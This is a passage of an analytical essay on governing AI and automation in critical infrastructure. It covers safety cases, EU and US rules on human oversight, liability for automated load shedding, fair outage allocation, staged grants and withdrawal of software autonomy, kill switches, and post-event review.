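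Defenders reply that a safety case can include a search for evidence against it. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes an approach by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy that attaches challenges to individual claims. For each challenge, engineers specify what would count as counter-evidence and monitor the running system for it. For the claim that a block at every switch protects crews, a challenge might be that salt water can disable the block. The counter-evidence would be a switch that misses its self-test after a coastal flood.

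The 2026 method goes further and recalculates confidence in a claim as evidence arrives. Subjective logic divides confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 100%. In its usual form, r favourable and s unfavourable observations give

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2), disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

After eight successful switch tests, belief is 80% and uncertainty 20%. If the next two tests fail, belief drops to 67% and disbelief rises to 17%. This makes failures harder to ignore, but a plain count treats all tests alike. Hundreds of successes in dry weather could obscure two failures in a flood, so engineers need separate counts for the conditions that matter.

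The reply answers only part of the objection, because people who believe in a system may also think of weak challenges to it. A utility can reduce this problem by paying a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, with access to the same data and enough time to run its own tests. Automation helps less. ENTRUST does record when no configuration meets the requirements, so its evidence is not all favorable. But it can test only the claims that people wrote into the argument, so it would have completed the floodgate's safety case without any check of the battery.

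## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

Even if a safety case satisfies the engineers, an operator must still follow the law and answer for any harm. As of December 2026, infrastructure companies have a lot of legal freedom in how they use AI. The European Union's main rules for AI in critical infrastructure will not apply for another year, and most American documents on the subject are only advice. Operators' current legal duties come mainly from older rules for each industry, which apply whatever software a company uses.

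### Which infrastructure AI the European rules cover

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act divides the duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, such as a utility that uses it.

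*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for purposes such as optimisation, efficiency or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

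The failure test matters because the provider determines the system's purpose. A company might sell a learned voltage controller as a way to reduce energy losses, but a wrong setting could disconnect power stations, so the controller may still be high-risk.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, are narrower. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they focus on whether the AI directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity from risks that could injure people or damage property. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, explains that they exclude AI that only informs people or optimises a process. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the result a "narrow gateway". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

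A test of physical integrity does not suit services whose loss is itself dangerous. Software that restores feeders may not protect any equipment, but a patient at home may die if it leaves their feeder without power. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Commission is monitoring proposals to add systems integral to reliability and continuity, which suggests that the present category does not clearly cover them.

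The table's fire alarm example comes from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, and the Act itself lists the ranking of emergency calls. The other rows are judgements that a court might disagree with.

| Software | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relay that sheds load at 49 hertz | Outside the Act | It follows a fixed rule that people wrote, so it is not AI in the Act's sense |
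| AI that controls a data centre's fire alarm | High-risk | It has a direct safety function |
| Learned controller that keeps voltage within limits | Probably high-risk | Its failure could damage equipment or black out a city |
| Learned planner that restores feeders | Unclear | Its purpose is to shorten outages, but a mistake could electrocute a repair crew |
| Learned closure system for a flood barrier | Unclear | The infrastructure entry covers water supply and does not mention flood protection |
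| AI that ranks emergency calls | High-risk | The Act has a separate entry for it |

A utility cannot avoid the high-risk category by adding a human approval step, because the draft guidelines treat human involvement as a way to comply with the rules, not as a factor in whether they apply. Some conventional planning software could also count as AI, even if it doesn't use machine learning. The 2026 amendment lists AI technologies for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, and one entry covers systems based on search and optimisation.

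### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people who oversee a system must be able to

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
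- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislators wrote no similar rule for power grids. Sharma and Pursiainen also conclude that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. A 2017 EU regulation requires grid operators to have automatic load shedding when the frequency falls.

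The stop button is harder to apply to infrastructure because stopping may not be safe. The sensible reading is that the button stops the AI while a fallback controller keeps the service running. If a utility had no fallback, its operators would be afraid to press the button.

The duty concerning over-reliance appears weak. A provider might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but experiments on complacency give little reason to expect that to be enough. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert, Walter, who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". The Act gives oversight a more modest role. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that it is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on risk management, accuracy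 and cybersecurity.

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", so an inspector has good grounds to ask for performance data. The share of planted mistakes that operators catch while handling a storm's workload would be much better evidence than a training certificate.

### When the European rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure systems described above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws.

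The legislators blamed the delay on missing technical standards and on countries that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one of the standards that providers can follow to be presumed compliant had appeared by October 2026.

Utilities that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, but under the amended text they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

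Systems in service before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so if a supplier lawfully sells one unit in November 2027, a utility can install an identical one in 2029 without triggering the high-risk duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

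The exemption is hard to apply to software that changes itself, because the amendment does not define a significant change in design. Under a related rule in the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and included them in the original assessment. By analogy, software that switches among configurations its designers described would probably remain exempt, while software that rewrites its own control rules might not.

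The exemption also gives utilities a reason to leave old systems unchanged. A company that redesigns a controller to make it safer may take on all the high-risk duties that competitors avoid by keeping the old design.

### Duties and advice in the United States

NERC's reliability standards bind companies that run the high-voltage grid, and these companies face penalties for violating standards that federal regulators have approved. The standards require certified system operators in real-time control positions and require each transmission operator to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by instructing others. The company keeps these duties when software recommends or carries out the action. NERC has also published an advisory white paper on AI in real-time grid operation.

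State regulators oversee most local networks, where software restores feeders. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations by 16 November. They must also disclose their AI policies and procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission's concerns include invented answers, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The uses the article mentions are relatively modest, such as predicting outages, analysing drone images and helping customers.

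The order's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Read literally, the definition could include restoration software that follows written rules, so the inventories may list automation that utilities have never called AI.

The commission plans to compare the utilities' procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. This could give voluntary advice practical force, because a utility that ignored it would have to explain why. One likely framework is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced a version for critical infrastructure in April 2026. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) lists predictable behaviour, explanations, fail-safe operation and gradual rather than sudden loss of performance among the needs this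 version will address. Its examples include robots with simple fail-safe controllers, and optimisation software that alerts its supervisors as its performance declines.

NIST also wants to help infrastructure companies state their requirements in a form that suppliers can act on, which could be the most useful part for a utility. For example, a contract could require the supplier to show that the system switches to its fallback within 100 milliseconds. Both sides can test that, whereas a general requirement for "trustworthy AI" is hard to enforce.

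### Testing the security agencies' advice

The most direct official advice on AI in operational technology is the December 2025 joint guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in six countries including Germany and Britain. It states that "humans are responsible for functional safety". It advises companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent information.

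This advice is sound for a decision that can wait ten minutes, but it needs interpretation when nobody can act in time, as with load shedding. The agencies' guidance concentrates on machine learning, which they distinguish from older automation such as fixed control logic and some dedicated safety systems. It therefore gives a utility no reason to require human approval before a relay operates its switch. People are responsible for the relay's action because they chose its settings and tested it.

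A learned voltage controller is a harder case. The agencies justify a human in the loop partly by "latency limitations", meaning that AI may respond too slowly for the equipment. But a person is even slower, so concern about delay supports simpler automation instead. Where AI is changing control logic, the agencies also suggest safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors that trigger human intervention. During a collapse like the Iberian one, those thresholds would have to trigger a fallback controller instead of a person.

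The threshold for returning to non-AI control also has to be set so that the system switches quickly enough. If a monitor checks the learned controller once a second, waits for three bad results in a row and then needs two seconds to start the fallback, the switch takes about five seconds. That was the time between the start of load shedding in Spain and the final collapse. A system without AI can also fail, as happened in Spain, so a utility also has to show that the fallback suits the failure.

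Finally, the agencies recommend that operators be able to return to "traditional automation or manual" control. If a floodgate has lost its communications link and its access road is under water, manual control is unavailable, so its operator has to choose traditional automation in advance.

The advice on language models is sounder, because none of these urgent cases needs one. When there is time to consult a model, there is usually time for trusted software or a person to check its answer.

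### Who answers when the software works as designed

Suppose a grid loses a large power station and load shedding saves it from collapse. The relays disconnect several feeders, including one that supplies a man on a breathing machine, and he dies. Nothing malfunctioned. The engineers had specified the trigger, the utility had chosen the feeders, a regulator had approved the plan, and the operator on shift had about two seconds to intervene.

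Sharma and Pursiainen warn that autonomy blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. The system can be left out because it cannot compensate anyone or be deterred by punishment. Establishing what each of the others could have decided differently, and when, helps to assign responsibility among them.

| Party | What they controlled | When they should answer |
|---|---|---|
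| Designer | What the software measures and how it responds | They missed a failure they could reasonably have foreseen, or hid a limitation |
| Owner | Whether to use the software, which feeders go first, staffing and records | They used it outside its stated conditions, or kept an outdated list of medical customers |
| Operator on shift | Only what they could learn and change in the time available | They ignored a clear warning that they had time to act on |
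| Regulator | The accepted level of risk and the approved limits | They approved the plan without checking the evidence, or ignored a known gap |

In this case the operator should bear no responsibility. Yet investigators often start with the person nearest the event, whose actions are the easiest to find in the records. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

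A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows why such cases are hard to judge. An Uber test car was driving itself when it killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had some control and failed to use it, but Uber had decided to rely on one person to watch for rare events, which people are known to do badly.

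The same question arises in a control room. If a company expects an operator to approve 100 plans an hour, it has largely determined how carefully anyone in that job could read a faulty plan.

Good records make it harder to blame the wrong person. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging the AI's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell who did what. A utility should also record when each of the AI's proposals appeared on screen, what information came with it and how many other proposals were waiting. The agencies advise companies to agree on roles with their suppliers beforehand and require them to report signs that the AI can give improper advice.

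There is a good case for making the owner liable first to the people harmed. The owner chose the software, benefits from it and can buy insurance. It can also recover money from a supplier whose product was defective. Victims should not have to work out which of several companies wrote the faulty rule. The main objection is that utilities would then avoid automation that saves lives on balance. To prevent this, owners should also be liable for leaving a task to people who could not possibly perform it in time.

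Existing law only partly follows this approach. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect without being at fault, and courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. But the man's family would have to show that the load shedding was defective, which is difficult if it did exactly what the approved plan required. A manufacturer can also escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements.

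American courts have sometimes protected utilities from claims to limit their losses. During the New York blackout of 1977, a tenant fell on a dark staircase in his building. Courts found the electricity company grossly negligent in causing the blackout, but in 1985 the state's highest court ruled in *Strauss v. Belle Realty* that the tenant could not sue the company over his fall because his landlord was the customer for the shared areas. When the law limits claims like this, or when nobody was at fault, a compensation fund paid for by all customers could spread a loss that would otherwise fall on one household.

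### Deciding who loses service

Choosing which feeders to disconnect is a decision about fairness as well as engineering. If a utility rotates the outages evenly, the time each eligible customer spends without power is

hours per day = 24 × share of demand to cut ÷ share of demand eligible for cuts.

Suppose a utility has to cut 20% of demand. If every feeder takes a turn, each loses power for 4.8 hours a day. If the utility exempts half the demand because those feeders serve hospitals, police stations and waterworks, the others lose power for 9.6 hours. If it exempts 80%, the remaining customers have no power all day. Exempting a feeder also protects every other customer on it, whether or not they need protection.

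In February 2021, the Texas grid operator ordered utilities to cut up to 20,000 megawatts during a winter storm. Some utilities had so few feeders available that they could not rotate the outages, and some homes stayed cold for days while others never lost power. Utilities also disconnected gas facilities that supplied power stations, because nobody had registered them as critical. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the grid operator has sovereign immunity, a legal protection that normally belongs to the state, which made it harder to claim compensation.

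Several principles could determine the order in which a utility restores service. Restoring the most customers first favours dense neighbourhoods. Equalising outage hours spreads the burden but treats a healthy adult the same as someone who depends on a medical machine. Putting medical need first protects the most vulnerable, but only if they have registered. Engineers' technical expertise doesn't qualify them to decide which principle is fairest, so a regulator or elected body should choose one in public, and the utility should translate it into the software's weights and lists.

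People can contest such a choice only if they can see its effects. Before the storm season, the utility could run the proposed rule on past storms and publish how many hours of power each district would have lost. It may have to keep the list of feeders secret from attackers, but an independent auditor can check it. Customers also need a way to register a medical need and appeal a refusal. There is no time for hearings during an emergency, but an operator should be able to add an exemption when a nursing home calls. Afterwards, the utility should publish the actual hours lost in each district and explain any departures from the rule.

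The EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain significant decisions based on high-risk AI, but this right does not cover AI used in critical infrastructure. The duty to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it also excludes such AI. Neither exclusion applies to AI that sets priorities for emergency services, which the Act lists separately. Someone whom dispatch software placed last may therefore be able to demand an explanation, while someone whose heating an automated system cut off for three days may have to rely on national law.

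Rescue priorities raise the same issue, with lives directly at stake. Suppose one team can search either a campsite or a farmhouse. Searching the campsite would raise the survival chances of 50 people by 2 percentage points each, while searching the farmhouse would raise those of 3 people by 30 points each. On average, the search would save 50 × 0.02 = 1.0 lives at the campsite and 3 × 0.30 = 0.9 at the farmhouse. A rule that maximises expected survivors sends the team to the campsite, while a rule that prioritises the people who can gain most from rescue sends it to the farmhouse. The estimates are far too rough for the difference of 0.1 to determine where the team should go.

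Emergency services should choose between such rules before a disaster, under a policy that the public can read and challenge. The commander on the scene may have information the software lacks, for example that the campers have already left. The commander should therefore be free to depart from the rule, and should record the reason for doing so.

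## Extending or withdrawing autonomy once the system is in use

Even after a utility has met its legal duties and completed a safety case, it knows little about how the software will behave on its network. It can find out at low risk by granting autonomy in stages and deciding beforehand what would lead it to withdraw a stage.

### Four stages

Suppose a utility with 1,000 feeder faults a year buys new restoration software. At first, the software only records the plan it would carry out for each fault, while the operators work as before without seeing these plans. Next it advises the operators, then it acts with their approval, and finally it acts by itself within operating limits.

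| Stage | Example of evidence for moving up | Example of an event that moves it back |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | No dangerous plan in 300 faults in a row | A dangerous plan restarts the count |
| Advice | Operators restore power faster with the software than without it, and catch at least 80% of planted mistakes | Operators catch fewer than 60% of planted mistakes |
| Action after approval | Six months and one major storm in which operators had to correct fewer than 1% of plans | A dangerous plan passes review |
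| Action within limits | No higher stage, but managers must renew the permission every year | One action that endangers a person, or four other wrong actions in a month |

The utility would record 300 faults in under four months. These support a claim that fewer than 1% of plans are dangerous, but only for ordinary faults. The utility should therefore require separate evidence before extending the software's autonomy to each type of change and to storms. The software might restore single feeders without approval in normal weather, while people still approve its plans, individually or in groups, during a hurricane.

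A weakness of silent running is that nobody carries out the software's plans, so engineers have to estimate their effects. If the software and the operator chose different tie switches, either may have been right. Engineers judge such cases more fairly if they compare the two plans without knowing which one the software produced.

A lower threshold for withdrawing autonomy shortens the delay in detecting a rise in errors but causes more false alarms. If 1% of the software's actions are wrong, the utility should expect an average of 0.8 wrong actions a month. Assuming the mistakes are independent, four or more would occur in one month by chance about once in eight years. If the error rate rises to 5%, four or more occur in 60% of months, so with a threshold of four the utility would usually detect the change within two months. With a threshold of three, it would detect the change in 79% of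 months but have a false alarm about every 19 months.

A new version of the software has no track record, even if the previous version had a good one. The utility can run the new version without acting on its output while the old version keeps working.

### What to measure

Wrong actions are easy to count, but the error rate can fall without the software making fewer of them. If ten of its 1,000 actions a year are wrong and it then starts to make 4,000 small voltage adjustments a year without error, its error rate falls from 1% to 0.2%. Engineers should therefore count each type of change separately and weight mistakes by their harm. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) describes a scale for weighting mistakes by protective relays and related equipment. Each mistake scores between about 0.3 and 1, depending on the voltage, the equipment, the cause and the type of mistake. An unknown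 cause raises the score because the mistake is more likely to recur.

The software's log may not show when it failed to take a needed action. To find these failures, engineers have to review each long outage and check whether the software could have restored service to anyone sooner.

If operators reverse 3% of the software's changes one year and 0.5% the next, the software may have improved or the operators may have stopped checking them. The utility can find out which by planting mistakes and seeing whether the operators catch them.

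Time spent in fallback should be reported separately for storms. Twenty hours a year is only 0.2% of the time, but if all twenty fell within 40 hours of severe weather, the main controller was unavailable for half the time when people needed it most. A year with no time in fallback also has a drawback, because nobody has seen the fallback controller work.

The last thing to measure is drift, the growing difference between the software's model and the real network. After each action, engineers can compare the predicted result with the measured one. If the software predicted 180 amps on a backup line and the meter shows 198, the error is +10%. Engineers should average these errors over many actions, keeping the plus and minus signs. An average near zero suggests that the errors come from noisy meters, while one that stays near +10% suggests that the model is missing some load.

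Control rooms already have trouble with drift. NERC reports that serious failures of the software that estimates the grid's current state, or tests whether the grid could survive the next fault, rose from six in 2023 to ten in 2024. Models of neighbouring networks were the main contributor. According to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*, state-estimation software in Texas found a solution more than 99.98% of the time in 2025, but the availability of its critical measurements was only 92.4%. The software can complete its calculation and still produce a result that doesn't match the grid.

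New customers can also make a model obsolete. In 2025, data centres twice cut their own demand by more than 1,000 megawatts at once (American Public Power Association, 2026). A model that treats them like homes and offices would not predict this.

### The record of grid protection

Protective relays provide the longest record of automatic action on the grid. After a circuit breaker operates on North America's high-voltage network, its owner normally has 120 days to determine whether the protection worked properly. A misoperation can be a failure to act, a delay or an unnecessary action, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). Unnecessary disconnections have long been the most common type.

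In 2024, utilities recorded 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations, a rate of 5.6%. T&D World's *A Strong, Reliable Grid* reports rates of 6.4% for 2020 and 7.1% for 2017, and Daily Energy Insider's *Report finds improved grid resilience to severe weather* gives 9.5% for 2015. The improvement is substantial but uneven. In Texas, the rate rose from 4.3% in 2024 to 6.0% in 2025. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) puts the western grid's rate at 4.55%, the lowest in five years, and WECC recorded 4.3% for the last quarter of 2025.

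Most misoperations with a known cause came from work that people did beforehand or from equipment that broke. NERC attributes 43% of the misoperations in 2024 to human performance. Incorrect settings caused 26% of the total, and mistakes in how staff left equipment after working on it caused another 9%. In the western grid, incorrect settings caused 41% of misoperations.

According to the *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026), a NERC working group planned to publish its first detailed annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, focusing on incorrect settings and failed relays. The group was also preparing a short paper on AI in protection systems and had discussed a tool that develops relay settings. Such a tool might prevent the most common human mistake, but it might also put the same wrong setting into hundreds of relays.

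A disaster requires many actions, so a 5.6% misoperation rate matters more than it would for a single action. If a storm causes 100 relay operations, five or six will be misoperations on average, and the chance of none is about 0.3% if they are independent. Misoperations occurred in 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances that NERC analysed for 2024. They did not necessarily cause all 34, but they are common in serious events.

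The misoperation rate can also mislead about whether protection is getting worse. In the northeastern region it rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. Flooding caused unusually many misoperations, and some equipment misoperated again before its owners had finished the repair. But the total number of operations also fell, probably because of better weather, tree-cutting or investment. If that total had stayed the same, the rate would have been 10.9%, so about a third of the increase came from the drop in operations.

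The misoperation rate measures whether protection systems did what their designers intended. Load shedding during the Iberian blackout worked as designed, so it would count as a success despite the blackout. A low misoperation rate is therefore weak evidence that the automation suits a disaster nobody planned for.

The grid can tolerate a relay error rate above 5% largely because most relays affect only a small area and other relays back them up. A program that can reconfigure a whole region lacks these safeguards, so a utility should not accept a 5% error rate from it just because relays have one.

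### Stopping the automation in an emergency

Switching the software off helps when it is doing harm faster than the network would deteriorate without it, as when Amazon's engineers disabled the failover that was removing healthy capacity. But if only the software is keeping the service up, switching it off does damage. For example, an operator who disables a fast voltage controller during a disturbance cannot adjust the voltage quickly enough by hand.

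Slower automation can be just as hard to replace if it does a lot of work. Suppose restoration software makes 40 switching changes an hour in a storm and the operators can make ten. If they switch the software off everywhere, the backlog grows by 30 changes an hour. They could instead take over the quarter of the network where it is making mistakes and leave it running elsewhere. The thresholds for moving software back a stage should also account for how much work the operators can take on. A dangerous fault justifies restricting the software immediately, but a restriction triggered by a fourth minor mistake can wait until the storm is over.

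For each function, managers should decide in advance what the network will do in the first ten minutes after they switch it off and who will take over its work. Often the right choice is to disable the planner but keep the relays and the fallback controller running.

The stop mechanism can itself fail. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, had successfully used a kill switch several times to disable faulty rules. On 5 December 2025, its engineers followed the standard procedure to disable some test rules. They had never used the switch on this type of rule, which runs another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, then hit an error when it looked for the rule's result. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its network failed to serve 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes.

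Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) still strongly supports kill switches, because every system eventually behaves in ways nobody expected and people then need a way to change it. That seems right, but a utility has to test the switch on every type of function it may need to stop. If there is time in a real emergency, operators should also try the switch at one site first.

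When people do take over, they should do so in steps:

1. The operator blocks optional changes, such as those that save energy, while protective functions continue.
2. The software finishes or undoes any switching sequence it has begun, so that no feeder stays half connected.
3. The screen shows the current configuration, the active limits and the next action the software had planned.
4. The operator takes one area or function and confirms having control, and the software stops sending commands there.
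5. The operator waits until the measurements show the effect of the first manual change before taking the next area.

If the software is issuing dangerous commands, the operator has to skip to the fourth step and sort out unfinished sequences afterwards.

Before operators hand control back after a stop, the software should discard every plan it made before the stop, because the network has changed since. It can then make new plans without carrying them out for an hour or so, while operators compare them with their own, and afterward regain control of one area at a time.

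### Undoing temporary settings

By the end of a storm, people and software may have changed hundreds of settings. Engineers may have lowered reserves and raised relay thresholds, operators may have exempted a nursing home from outages, and mobile stations may have tilted their antennas to cover areas served by failed stations nearby. Any of these changes can cause trouble months later if nobody undoes it. This is a realistic worry, since the 9% of misoperations that came from how staff left equipment amounts to nearly 100 cases in 2024.

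To make the clean-up easier, the log entry for each change should record the old value, the reason, the person responsible and a review date when the change is made. After the storm, engineers can compare the running configuration with a copy from before it, which also reveals changes that nobody recorded. They can't simply restore the copy, because some of the equipment it describes no longer exists and some temporary changes may be worth keeping.

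The order in which engineers reverse changes also matters. Suppose they raised a relay's threshold from 400 to 500 amps so that a backup line could carry 450 amps while serving extra customers. They have to move those customers back before lowering the threshold, or the relay would disconnect the line and everyone on it. Letting the higher threshold expire automatically could cause the same outage, so on the expiry date the system should normally alert a person instead of changing the setting.

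### Reviewing a decision after the event

Investigators need to establish what data the software had when it acted, which may not have matched actual conditions. The log therefore has to include each measurement as the software received it, with the times of measurement and arrival. It also has to include the model version, the limits in force and the options the software rejected.

Logs need accurate clocks. In the Iberian blackout, groups of power plants disconnected about a second apart. If the clocks behind two logs had differed by two seconds, investigators could have mistaken an effect for its cause.

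With such a log, engineers can replay the event. They first feed the recorded data to the same version of the software and check that it makes the same decision. If it doesn't, the log is missing something, or the software makes random choices and has to be run many times. Engineers then change one thing at a time, such as the age of a measurement. A replay becomes less certain once the software chooses a different action, because from then on the simulator has to calculate how the network would have responded.

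Knowing how a decision turned out can distort a reviewer's judgement of it. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) that people rate the same decision more highly if it happens to turn out well. Suppose software had two plans for keeping a town supplied with power, one with a 90% chance of success and the other with a 70% chance. It chose the first, and the town lost power. If the estimates were sound, the choice was right and penalising the software would be a mistake. Now suppose the software energised a line using a four-hour-old list of crew positions, and nobody happened to be there. The result was good, but the action was dangerous and should move the software back a stage.

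Reviewers can reduce this bias by judging the decision from the data available at the time, before they learn the result. They should also review a sample of successes, as the North American rules do by covering breaker operations whether or not anything went wrong. Outcomes still matter when many are considered together. If ten plans each had a 90% chance of success, the chance of five or more failing would be about 1 in 600, so if five do fail, the estimates are almost certainly wrong.

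### Years without an incident

Oversight weakens during a long quiet period because each reduction looks harmless. Managers postpone a drill, operators approve plans in 40 seconds instead of three minutes, and someone silences a monitor that keeps raising false alarms. The clean record then seems to justify giving the software more freedom.

A record without failures may show only that no severe event has tested the software. If a utility's area has a 20% chance of a severe storm each year, there is a 33% chance of five years without one. Managers should therefore report how many severe events the software has faced alongside the number of failures.

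Drills can supply some of the missing tests and slow the loss of manual skill. A utility could switch off the automation in one district every quarter, on a calm day, with staff ready to restore it. It could also test each stop function monthly and cut the link to a remote site once a year. At least one exercise should continue through the clean-up, and staff should have to find a few temporary settings hidden among the normal ones. Cloudflare faced a similar problem after its two outages in late 2025. Its *Code Orange* repairs, completed in 2026, included new emergency procedures and measures to stop the improvements from eroding.

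If the software's permission to act without approval has an expiry date, its autonomy does not continue just because nobody reviewed it. The software returns to acting only after approval unless a manager renews the permission using recent evidence, such as the last drill, the drift figures and the share of planted mistakes that operators caught. Renewal can also become a formality, so the decision should go to someone whose budget does not depend on the automation.

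Expiry dates can themselves cause failures. NERC lists an expired licence for a secure network connection among the reasons some grid operators lost both monitoring and control in 2024. A permission to act should therefore expire outside the storm season, after several warnings, and the relays and fallback controllers that keep the service running should never depend on a permission that expires.
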